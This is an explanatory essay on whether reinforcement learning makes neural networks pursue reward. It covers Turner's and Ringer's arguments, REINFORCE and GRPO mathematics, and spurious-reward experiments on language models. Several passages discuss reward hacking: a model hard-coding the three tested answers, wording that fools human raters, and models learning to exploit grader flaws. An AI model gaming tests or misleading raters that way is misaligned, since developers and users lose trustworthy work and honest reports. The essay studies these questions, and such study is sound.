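# Does a neural network want reward during training?

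## Two accounts of what reward does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, and the attempt gets a score, usually called the reward. The training procedure uses the reward to change the program so that later attempts tend to score higher. Developers have used this method to train programs that play board games and video games, control robots and, more recently, answer questions and write software.

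Nearly all of these programs are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. The output it gives for a particular input depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training sets them automatically, starting from more or less random values and changing them in many small steps.

In reinforcement learning, it helps to think of the network as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In chess, the situation is the position and the action is a move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. One complete attempt at a task, such as a whole game or a whole answer, is called an episode. When the episode ends, a grader computes the reward, which is a number, and passes it to the training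 procedure. The grader may be test code, a human rater or another model that imitates human raters.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in large amounts of text, some of it about machine learning. They then train it with reinforcement learning, partly on people's ratings of its answers and partly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. So the model can already write sensibly about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

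Suppose a model is being trained on programming problems, and a grader gives it 1 if its program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. After enough problems, the model's programs pass more often. People agree that this happens but disagree about why.

### The dog, the biscuit and the sleeper

On the incentive account, the model wants reward and changes its behaviour to get more of it. Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) illustrates this with an explanation he might give his parents. A dog is given a biscuit when it sits on command. It likes biscuits, works out that sitting on command brings more of them, and sits. The common picture of reinforcement learning is the same, with the computer in place of the dog and reward in place of the biscuit.

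Ringer describes this picture in order to reject it, and he shows how easily it enters arguments about safety. One such argument is that if people reward a model for answers they approve of, and people can be fooled, then a model that wants reward will fool them. Ringer thinks most researchers who argue this way are using shorthand for something more careful, but he says he had believed it literally.

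He describes ordinary training as less direct. The model acts through a batch of episodes, and a reward function, which is a program or formula, computes a reward for each one. The training algorithm then changes the parameters so that actions from high-scoring episodes become more likely and actions from low-scoring ones less likely. The model does not receive the reward number at any step.

Ringer asks the reader to pretend that the model is conscious and to follow training from its point of view. It wakes in some environment with no memories, does a number of things, and blacks out. Then it wakes again, with no memories, and does some more things. In between, something has altered its mind a little, so that certain actions come more readily. In the programming example, the episode ends when the model finishes its program. The tests run afterwards, and the training algorithm receives the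 1 or the 0.

According to the reinforcement account, reward changes the network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, whatever the network was aiming at, if anything. One network might write a correct program out of habit, another by a lucky guess, and a third because it hoped for a high score. The algorithm would make all three more likely to write that program again.

Ringer also tells a grimmer story, in which a breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do, kills the rest, and repeats. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog was ever given a biscuit. His slogan is that reinforcement learning works by selection and not by incentive. Under the usual training methods, a network likewise never receives its reward. But the story fits training less closely than the story of the sleeper does, because a breeder picks among dogs that already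 differ, whereas these methods keep a single network and change its parameters in a direction that the algorithm calculates. A commenter under Ringer's post also points out that an engineer could feed the reward to the model as an input.

### Where the dispute comes from

The point is older than Ringer's post. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analysed the case in which a trained network is itself an optimizer, meaning that it pursues an objective of its own. That objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, presented the idea in a talk and then in an essay, *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019).

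Mikulik distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. A bottle cap is optimised for its purpose but pursues nothing. Humans evolved through a process that favours whatever replicates, yet people mostly do not care about replication as such. If they did, he remarks, donating eggs and sperm would be much more popular. They care about families and legacies, which tend to go along with replication. So we cannot infer that a network pursues reward, or anything else, from the fact that training optimised it for reward. These examples do not show how often neural networks do pursue reward.

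Alex Turner took the argument further in July 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He cites Mikulik's essay for the point that a system optimised by reward need not optimise for it, then adds that trained systems probably won't try hard to optimise any reward signal and that reward should not count as a description of a goal. He also objects to the word "reward" because it sounds like something anyone would be glad to have. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead, which describes what reward does and makes it much less tempting to assume that a system must crave it. Ringer wrote five months later and describes his own post as largely a restatement of part of Turner's in language he finds clearer.

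Turner also defines a reward optimizer, which he doubts will appear, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, the agent would choose getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward. To qualify, the programming model would have to choose a recorded score of 1 for a program it never wrote over a working program that the grader marks 0. The definition concerns only choices, so a system can meet it without explicitly representing reward. High scores alone are not enough to identify a reward optimizer, because the reward and the finished task mostly come together in ordinary training. A policy that pursues one will look much like a policy that pursues the other until a situation offers only one of them.

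Readers have often taken the essay's title as a single thesis. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner counts three claims in it, having marked only two at the time:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained system is trying to get.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal.

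The claim about definition is the safest. It counters the argument that a system trained by reinforcement learning must be a reward maximizer because that is what reinforcement learning means. Turner writes in his follow-up that prominent writers in 2022 were forecasting disaster on roughly this basis, and he names an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the risks of AI. Whether or not those forecasts are right, what a network pursues is an empirical question that a definition can't settle.

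The claim that reward functions do not represent goals is harder to judge. It seems right about how reward acts on a network, but less clearly right about what the people who write reward functions mean by them. Turner says that most practitioners read a reward function as a statement of how good outcomes are, such as having the trash put away. He would rather read it as a schedule of reinforcement, in which reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever parts of the network lead it to recognize trash, go towards it and put it in the can. His best example is reward shaping, which gives extra reward for steps along the way. An engineer may reward a robot for moving closer to the trash can even though nobody values closeness to trash cans, so that reward is plainly a training tool. But a grader that gives 1 for passing all the tests does look like the developers' crude attempt to write down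 what they want.

The claim about what trained systems will pursue is a prediction, and Turner hedged it in several places. The word "primarily" leaves room for weaker, secondary desires for reward, which he expected in generally intelligent systems. A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions based on their scores and do not plan with a model of the environment. Turner also concedes in the essay that he had not yet analysed what changes when the network starts out as a pretrained language model, which is a large gap now that so much of the argument is about language models. In the follow-up, he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He correctly notes that his other two claims would hold even if the prediction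 failed, because a system might come to pursue reward in fact without doing so by definition.

### What the algorithm maximizes and what the policy aims at

Turner begins his essay by quoting a standard textbook, which describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This description leaves open which of two things does the maximizing.

A little notation keeps them apart. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, and let π_θ(a | s) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Let τ be an episode and R(τ) its reward. The average reward that the policy would collect over many episodes is then

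J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with episodes τ drawn by acting according to π_θ.

The training algorithm changes θ to raise J(θ). Reward appears in J(θ), so the algorithm has to use it. In the ordinary set-up, reward does not appear in π_θ(a | s), the calculation the network carries out when it acts. Mikulik likewise says that the policy reaches each decision independently of the reward signal, and that reward only adjusts the policy between decisions.

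"It maximizes reward" therefore fairly describes the algorithm's purpose, even though the algorithm rarely reaches a true maximum. Whether it also fairly describes the policy depends on what calculation the parameters have come to encode. The same ambiguity arises in biology, where saying that natural selection favours reproductive success describes the process of selection and doesn't imply that animals think about reproduction.

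Much of the dispute comes from confusing the learning procedure with the trained policy, since people call both the "agent." Turner collects passages from well-known papers as evidence that the field mistakenly believes reward is the target. In one, the agent's job is "to find a policy" that maximizes reinforcement over the long run. That is true of the learning procedure, but an agent whose job is to find a policy can't be the policy. Turner answers that the confusion goes deeper than loose phrasing, because he wrote a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and still believed that reward was the target. Ringer also admits to having been confused. Their two accounts are good evidence that the confusion exists, but poor evidence of how common it is.

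*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) distinguishes between a reinforcement learning agent's success metric, which is the output of its reward function, and its target states, which are the states its learned policy leads it to pursue. Optimizing for the metric typically gives the agent its target states, but the two can differ.

Keeping the algorithm and the policy apart also shows that the reinforcement side claims too much. People can pursue something they will never observe, such as fame after death, because they have an idea of it. Similarly, a network with some internal representation of how a grader will score an answer could choose answers by that representation, although the score itself never enters the calculation. Ringer is therefore wrong to think it obvious that a learned goal will not be "get more reward" because the model never sees the reward. Mikulik's similar argument, that nothing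 can pursue what it has no direct access to, fails for the same reason. Ringer's own repaired version of the deception argument comes close to granting that a model could pursue reward in this way. He allows that training could favour a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the raters' scores, and says such a model really would "want" to score well by its own internal measure.

The mechanics of training support only the claim that rewarding a network can make the rewarded behaviour more common without giving the network a desire for reward.

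### The giraffe's neck

A need-based explanation attributes a trait to its bearer's need or desire for it, but gives no mechanism by which the need produces the trait. A familiar example is that giraffes grew long necks because they needed to reach high leaves. A selection explanation would be that longer-necked giraffes left more offspring, regardless of what any giraffe needed or wanted.

"The model learned to pass the tests because it wanted reward" has the same form. Is the incentive account a mistake of the same kind?

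The comparison with the giraffe holds if the want is missing, or if it is present but plays no part in producing the behaviour. But the comparison may be unfair to the incentive account in one respect. A giraffe can't lengthen its neck by wanting to, whereas a model that already had some idea of its grader, and some inclination to please it, could choose the answer it expected to score well. If that answer did score well, the training algorithm would make that way of choosing more likely in future, so reinforcement would be the mechanism behind the want.

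## How one reward changes a network

Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, and developers use several versions of them to train language models. One update goes like this:

1. The network turns the situation into a probability for each available action, and a random draw picks one. This repeats until the episode ends.
2. The grader computes the reward.
3. For every parameter, the training algorithm works out how much a small increase would raise or lower the logarithm of the probability of the actions just taken. This list of numbers, one per parameter, is the gradient.
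4. The algorithm multiplies the gradient by the reward, or by the amount by which the reward beat some baseline.
5. The algorithm adds a small multiple of the result to the parameters.

The next episode then begins with a slightly different network.

### The REINFORCE formula

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave these steps a general form and called it REINFORCE. For an episode with a single reward at the end, the change to the parameters is

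Δθ = α (R(τ) − b) Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

As before, θ stands for the parameters, π_θ for the policy, τ for the episode and R(τ) for its reward. The other symbols are:

- Δθ is the change that the algorithm makes to the parameters.
- α is the step size, a positive number that sets how far one update can move them.
- b is the baseline, a number to compare the reward with. It can be zero.
- a_t and s_t are the action and the situation at step t of the episode.
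- ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the gradient from step 3 above. It gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that action a_t becomes more likely in situation s_t.
- Σ_t adds up these gradients over all the actions in the episode.

The difference R(τ) − b is the simplest kind of advantage, which measures how far an episode's reward is above or below the baseline. Training raises the probabilities of the episode's actions when the advantage is positive and lowers them when it is negative.

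The probability of a series of actions is a product, which the logarithm turns into a sum. The logarithm also corrects for how often the policy takes each action. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so the update is large when the policy takes a rare action. Without that correction, common actions could become favored just because they are updated more often.

Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points in a direction that raises expected reward. If every parameter has the same step size, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of J(θ), the average reward from the previous section. This is the sense in which training maximizes reward. A single update, however, depends on one random episode and may well lower expected reward.

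### A worked example with two actions

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B, and its only parameters are two numbers, one for each action. These numbers are called logits. The probability of A is

π(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)),

where z_A and z_B are the logits. Both start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The policy happens to pick A and the reward is 1. The step size is also 1, and there is no baseline.

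The gradient for the logit of the action taken is 1 minus that action's probability, and the gradient for the other logit is minus the other action's probability. These are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The reward and the step size are both 1, so the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the policy picks A again and earns another 1, the probability rises only to 0.82, because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more probable.

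Suppose A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. The starting policy earns 0.5 on average, which is a natural baseline. When the policy picks A, the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the logits move to 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of A rises to 0.62, instead of 0.73 without a baseline.

The baseline also changes the update when the policy picks B. Without it, the reward of 0 makes the gradient zero, so the network doesn't change. With it, the advantage is −0.5, which lowers B's logit by 0.25 and raises A's by the same amount.

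| Action taken | Reward | Probability of A afterwards, no baseline | Probability of A afterwards, baseline 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Either way, A's logit rises by 0.25 on average. The baseline only removes the variation caused by which action happens to be sampled. Williams's proof allows any baseline that does not depend on the action taken, though he notes that the proof gives no reason to prefer one to another.

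Using a baseline also means that a large reward doesn't necessarily have a large effect. If a grader started adding 100 to every score, the average would rise by 100 too, and a network trained with the average as its baseline would change exactly as it would have without the extra 100. So we can't infer much about how much training changed a network from how much reward it got.

### Comparing answers in a group

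A language model's actions are tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the last token's reward is the score for the whole answer and every earlier token's reward is zero.

The algorithm still needs a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way to get one, called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

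A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward of answer i and A_i is its advantage.

Suppose the model writes four programs for one problem and only one passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the passing program more likely and the three failures less likely.

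If three of the four programs had passed, each passing program would have had an advantage of only 0.58, although its reward would still have been 1. For answers graded right or wrong, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a right answer as the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, where a lone right answer would get an advantage of √63, or about 7.9. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* warns that a rare success may be a lucky guess and would still get this large weight.

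When all four programs pass, or all four fail, every score equals the average and the comparison produces no change. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which the update counts as zero.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these sets of programs "silent groups". DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and draws replacements. It discards more as training goes on, because the model gets more problems entirely right. A model that got full marks on every problem would receive the highest possible reward without being changed by it.

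When all the answers in a group get the same score, the scores produce no update in GRPO, because it compares the answers with one another. Some other methods compare each answer with a fixed number, so they still update the network in this case. GRPO also includes a separate penalty that keeps the network close to an earlier copy of itself, and that penalty can change the parameters slightly even then.

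Silent groups are common when a problem is very hard. If each answer has probability p of being correct, a group of G answers is all correct or all incorrect, and therefore silent, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. If a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, a group of four answers is silent about 96% of the time, and a group of 64 about 53%. *Where Groups Split* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to choose which problems to train on. Training on groups of answers works well enough when the model can already solve the problems some of the time. In *DeepSeekMath*, training this way on about 144,000 questions raised the model's score on a competition mathematics benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

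### Reward arrives after the behaviour

The REINFORCE formula uses the reward, R(τ), only in the update, after the network has finished acting. The network does not receive reward as an input unless a designer makes it one.

In Williams's equations, each unit's output depends only on its inputs and its weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. The learning rule uses the reward afterwards to adjust the weights. Older descriptions can make the reward sound like a treat given to the network, as when Williams writes of a reinforcement value "delivered to the net" at the end of each episode.

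The same is true of a much simpler machine. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie devised a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, one for each position. Each box held coloured beads, with a different colour for each possible move. To choose a move, someone drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, they added beads to the boxes used in play or took some out, depending on the result. This procedure made winning moves more likely, even though matchboxes do not want beads.

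### Actions that the policy never tries

An action that the policy never takes gets no direct credit, however high its reward would have been. For example, say a policy has three actions, A, B and C, each with a logit of 0 and so a probability of 0.33. A would get a reward of 1 and C a reward of 10. If the policy picks A, an update with a step size of 1 and no baseline raises A's probability to 0.58 and lowers C's to 0.21. C's reward has no effect on the update because it was never computed.

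C can become more likely indirectly. If A scored below the baseline, the update would lower A's probability and raise B's and C's by the same amount, regardless of the reward either would have received.

Turner relies on this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that the conditions of theorems guaranteeing that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward do not hold in practice. Drugs on the other side of the world might be extremely rewarding, but that alone does not make anyone travel there to take them. He says an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so capable systems will not explore that way.

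The argument is correct that a high reward cannot shape a system through this formula if the system has never obtained it. But what a policy tries depends on the probabilities it already has. A pretrained language model was trained on text about tests, graders and people who cheat on exams, so its first attempts at a programming problem are far from random. It may try a trick that a network starting from scratch would almost never try, and the reward can then reinforce it.

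### Dividing the credit among actions

Most episodes contain many actions, and only some of them matter to the result. Working out how much each one contributed is called credit assignment. REINFORCE handles it crudely by multiplying the gradient for every action in the episode by the same number. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that if the result is good, all the actions are "reinforced", meaning their probabilities go up.

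GRPO with one score per answer is just as crude. *DeepSeekMath* allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens and gave every token in an answer the same advantage. *Back to Basics* (2024) treats a whole answer as a single action, which gives the same gradient because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Turner's description of credit assignment overstates what methods like these do. In his example, someone eats pizza, the taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions responsible. Whether or not this is accurate for brains, REINFORCE does not identify which parts of an output were responsible for the reward. If a program contains a pointless loop and passes the tests, the update makes the loop more likely along with everything else in the program.

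Credit is poorly assigned in any one episode, but the errors tend to cancel over many episodes, provided that training goes on long enough and the steps are small. If the loop makes no difference to the score, it will appear in failing programs as well as passing ones, and the pushes up and down will average out at about zero. An action that does help will be pushed up more than down.

Other methods divide the credit more finely. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains a second network to predict the final score from each point in the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an answer that scores 0.73. The prediction starts at 0.45 and climbs to 0.73 by the last token, so the first token gets an advantage of 0.28 and the last gets none. A token gets credit when the final score is higher than the prediction at that point, whether or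 not the token caused the success. PPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change an action's probability, a feature that GRPO keeps.

### Does reward reinforce computations?

People who defend the reinforcement account often say, not quite accurately, that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. The phrase is popular because it seems to describe the thinking behind the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

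Turner originally wrote in his essay that, in policy-gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. On 15 November 2022, he added a note saying that this is not true in general. He changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which shapes the network's thinking. Some of the old wording remains, including the claim that reward's actual effect is to "reinforce computations which lead to it", so readers can easily pick up the claim he withdrew.

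In a small example, a single unit determines whether a program should sort a list. Its inputs are three features of the task, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of sorting. Positive weights raise this probability and negative weights lower it.

In one task, all three features are present. Their weights add up to 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, which gives a 0.73 probability of sorting. The unit sorts, the program passes and the reward is 1. For a unit of this kind, Williams's rule adds the step size times the reward times (1 − 0.73) to the weight of every feature present. With a step size of 1, each of the three weights rises by about 0.27.

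| Feature of the task | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It asks for a median | 2.00 | 2.27 |
| It ends with "thank you" | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| It says that speed matters | −1.00 | −0.73 |

The request for a median did lead the unit to sort, and its influence grew, as the phrase implies. But the weight on the "thank you" rose by the same amount, even though the "thank you" had no influence on the decision. On a later task with a "thank you" and neither of the other features, the unit would now sort with probability 0.57 instead of 0.50. The update created a small computation that did not exist when the unit acted. It also weakened the influence of the remark about speed, which had been part of the calculation before the reward.

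A computation can also cause the rewarded behaviour but get almost no reinforcement. If the unit had already had a 99% chance of sorting, each weight would have risen by only 0.01.

In all these cases, the gradient measures how a change in each parameter would affect the probability of the action. The parameters with the most effect are often the ones that helped produce the action, but not always. The same holds in a large network, where an update also changes how the network computes its features.

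Turner gives a more careful version of his claim in a footnote. He thinks that training changes a network more easily in ways that use concepts it already has. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. The toy example partly fits this, because an absent feature gets no change. But the claim is about what networks tend to learn, and it does not follow from the formula alone.

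If an inclination to please the grader already favours a rewarded answer, the update will tend to strengthen it, along with everything else that favours the answer. The update could also give some influence to a representation that had none, such as the network's knowledge that a grader exists, as it did with the "thank you". Turner allows that credit assignment might connect a prediction of reward to an action and so form a new motive, but he calls this only one of many directions learning could take. He thinks training would reinforce a reward motive more directly if the system were already acting for the sake of reward. So "reinforces existing computations" is too reassuring if it is taken to mean that a motive must already affect behaviour before training can strengthen it.

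### Reasoning that the model writes down

The phrase is close to literally true for the chain of thought that many language models write before they answer. The policy samples the tokens of this reasoning just as it samples the tokens of the answer, so each has its own term in the REINFORCE sum. The calculations inside the network have no such term, and training changes them only through their effect on token probabilities.

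Suppose the model reasoned in writing before each of the four programs. Before the one that passed, it wrote that the list might be empty, restated the problem twice, and stated wrongly that the input is always sorted. The note about empty lists was useful, the restatement was padding, and the false statement happened to do no harm, but all three get the same advantage of 1.73. An equally sensible note about empty lists before a program that failed would get −0.58. *ARCA* (2026) describes the same uniform spreading for other methods that give one reward per answer.

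Averaging over many attempts corrects some of this. If a false claim leads to wrong programs, training will eventually make it less likely. But reward alone doesn't consistently push the network towards or away from a false claim that has no effect on the score. The same is true of padding, unless the training method accounts for length. *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a right answer of 100 tokens gets ten times the push of one in a right answer of 1,000.

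Misleading wording can also get higher scores than harmless wording. If a confident explanation makes human raters overlook a mistake, answers that include it will score above average, and training will make the explanation more common. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the raters.

Making a sentence more likely is different from strengthening the motive it expresses. Suppose a model writes that the tests cover only three inputs, then writes a program that hard-codes those three answers and passes. The update makes both the remark and the hard-coded program more likely. Because each token depends on the text before it, writing the remark may make hard-coding more likely next time. But the update would be the same even if the remark had not affected whether the model hard-coded the answers.

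## Experiments on what a reward strengthens

If reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, what a model learns should depend heavily on what it already tended to do. Since 2025, several groups have tested this on language models by giving different models the same reward, or by giving rewards unrelated to the answers.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialized mathematics model, on a large set of mathematics problems. They used GRPO, which compares answers within a group, and changed only the reward rule between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

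| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in accuracy on MATH-500, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer, right or wrong | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the original model often gave | +24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | +21.4 |
| Any answer with its result in a box | +13.8 |

The coin-toss result is hard for the incentive account to explain. Every answer had the same chance of a reward, so a model that improves in order to earn reward had no reason to improve. Rewarding wrong answers should have made such a model worse, though Shao and colleagues suggest that many of those answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. But the reinforcement account doesn't obviously predict the coin-toss result either. Coin tosses raise and lower the probability of right and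 wrong answers equally often, so one would expect the changes to cancel over many updates.

Part of the explanation is that the model already wrote a Python program in 65% of its answers and made up the output, because it couldn't run the program. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. By the end of training with coin-toss rewards, as many as 95.6% of the answers contained code. Averaged over several of the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

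Shao and colleagues also raised the model's accuracy to 64.4% without training it, by starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" so that it would write code. The same words lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The Llama models had no useful habit of this kind, and training them with rewards decided by coin toss mostly failed to improve them or made them worse. OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from meaningless rewards but improved when it was rewarded for correct answers.

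It is still unclear why random rewards favour an existing habit. When the chance of a reward was zero, there was no training signal and the model did not change. For the other cases, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one batch of attempts can change a token's probability. With the usual setting, training stops pushing a token up once it is 20% more probable than before. A token with a probability of 0.50 can reach 0.60, but one at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, so the limit leaves common tokens more room to grow. With clipping switched off, random rewards gave no dependable gain, although some runs improved by luck.

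In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation. In their runs with the same model, the limit never applied to more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary, random part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping. This calculation is less decisive than it looks, because random pushes partly cancel while steady ones add up. A steady push could catch up with random ones 17 times its size after about 300 updates (17² = 289).

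Their experiments are better evidence. Accuracy often rose when models were trained without clipping, and sometimes fell when they were trained with it. Without clipping, a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Its training then became unstable and its accuracy dropped sharply.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random grading does less damage to stronger models. On their measure, if 8 answers in a group of 16 are right, grading by coin toss removes a useful signal of size 4 on average, compared with 1.75 if 14 are right. But by the same formula, correct grading would have given a signal of exactly that size, so the average push towards right answers is zero in both cases. The smaller loss may explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why the accuracy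 goes up.

### Answers the model had memorized

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a problem with the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. Its pretraining data had evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems.

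Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's accuracy on these problems, but rewards decided by coin toss did not reliably improve it. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. They also found that the original model did much better on MATH-500 without its chat template, the standard text placed around a question. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without the template.

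This is a serious objection to the idea that random rewards teach mathematics. It only slightly weakens the reinforcement account, because recalling a memorized answer is also something the model could already do.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this recall inside the network, which processes text in a series of layers. They copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Copying worked well up to layers 18 to 20, but much less well from layer 21. They conclude that the middle layers trigger the recall of a stored answer and that training reshaped the later layers to use it. They could also raise or lower the model's scores on the contaminated tests by scaling the signals of particular neurons. They found no comparable pattern in Llama.

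They also measured the probability the model assigned to the memorized answers and to the full text, including the problem. During training on wrong rewards, the answers became more probable and the full text became less probable. In Llama and OLMo2, both became less probable.

Yan and colleagues counted a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right after it, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. On a newer test that they used as a clean comparison, accuracy also rose slightly, on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They think this gain may come from better formatting and from abilities the model already had.

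### The same answers and rewards for two models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two saved versions of OLMo2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of its main pretraining, and the later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected, more task-focused text. One version answered newly generated arithmetic problems, and coin tosses decided the rewards. Both versions then trained on the same answers with the same rewards. The experimenters repeated this 16 times with each version's answers.

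| Version that wrote the answers | Version in training | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Final accuracy in the best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The rewards were identical in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. Memorized test answers can't fully explain the result, because the problems were new.

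The average gains from random rewards were modest, however, so the best runs overstate the effect. In separate trials on twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. This variation might also be why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable gain on clean problems.

In another trial, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, which left no problem to solve. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The coin-toss rewards could only strengthen what the model did in response to the prompt, and the instruction seems to have been enough to make it do something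 useful.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, leaves the cause of these gains open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. But it says the studies agree that a model's existing tendencies can matter more than the grader's accuracy.

### New abilities, or old ones made more frequent

These results raise the question of whether reward ever creates new behaviour or only makes existing behaviour more common. Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

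Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Its chance of at least one success is about 72% in 128 attempts and nearly 100% in 1,024. Training that raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 50% therefore hardly changes pass@1,024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models could produce correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts before any reinforcement learning. For problems like these, training can make a rare success common without adding an ability.

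Wu and colleagues report that correct rewards took Qwen beyond the original model's ceiling on their fresh arithmetic problems, but they treat success within 16 attempts as a plausible ceiling. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has about an 8% chance of solving it within 16 and a 99% chance within 1,024. An ability the original model already had could therefore look new when measured over 16 attempts but not over 1,024.

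Other results also suggest that frequency is not the only factor. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and later wrote less, as its reasoning in prose became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this to suggest that the model was learning something real. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo2 with the same correct rewards. Both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

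One possible reason is that an average success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across problems. If a model always solves 3.5% of the problems and never solves the rest, its answers to any given problem all get the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. If it instead solves each problem 3.5% of the time, many groups of answers contain both successes and failures, which GRPO can learn from. Mao and colleagues do not test this explanation.

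A model can also be too weak for reward to help. After only 34 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo2 gained 0.4 points on average from correct rewards. At the end of its main pretraining, it gained 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%. The same holds for bad behaviour. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model that never happens to find a flaw in its grader can't learn to exploit it, and Llama-3.1-8B was hard to train to cheat even after researchers primed it to, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

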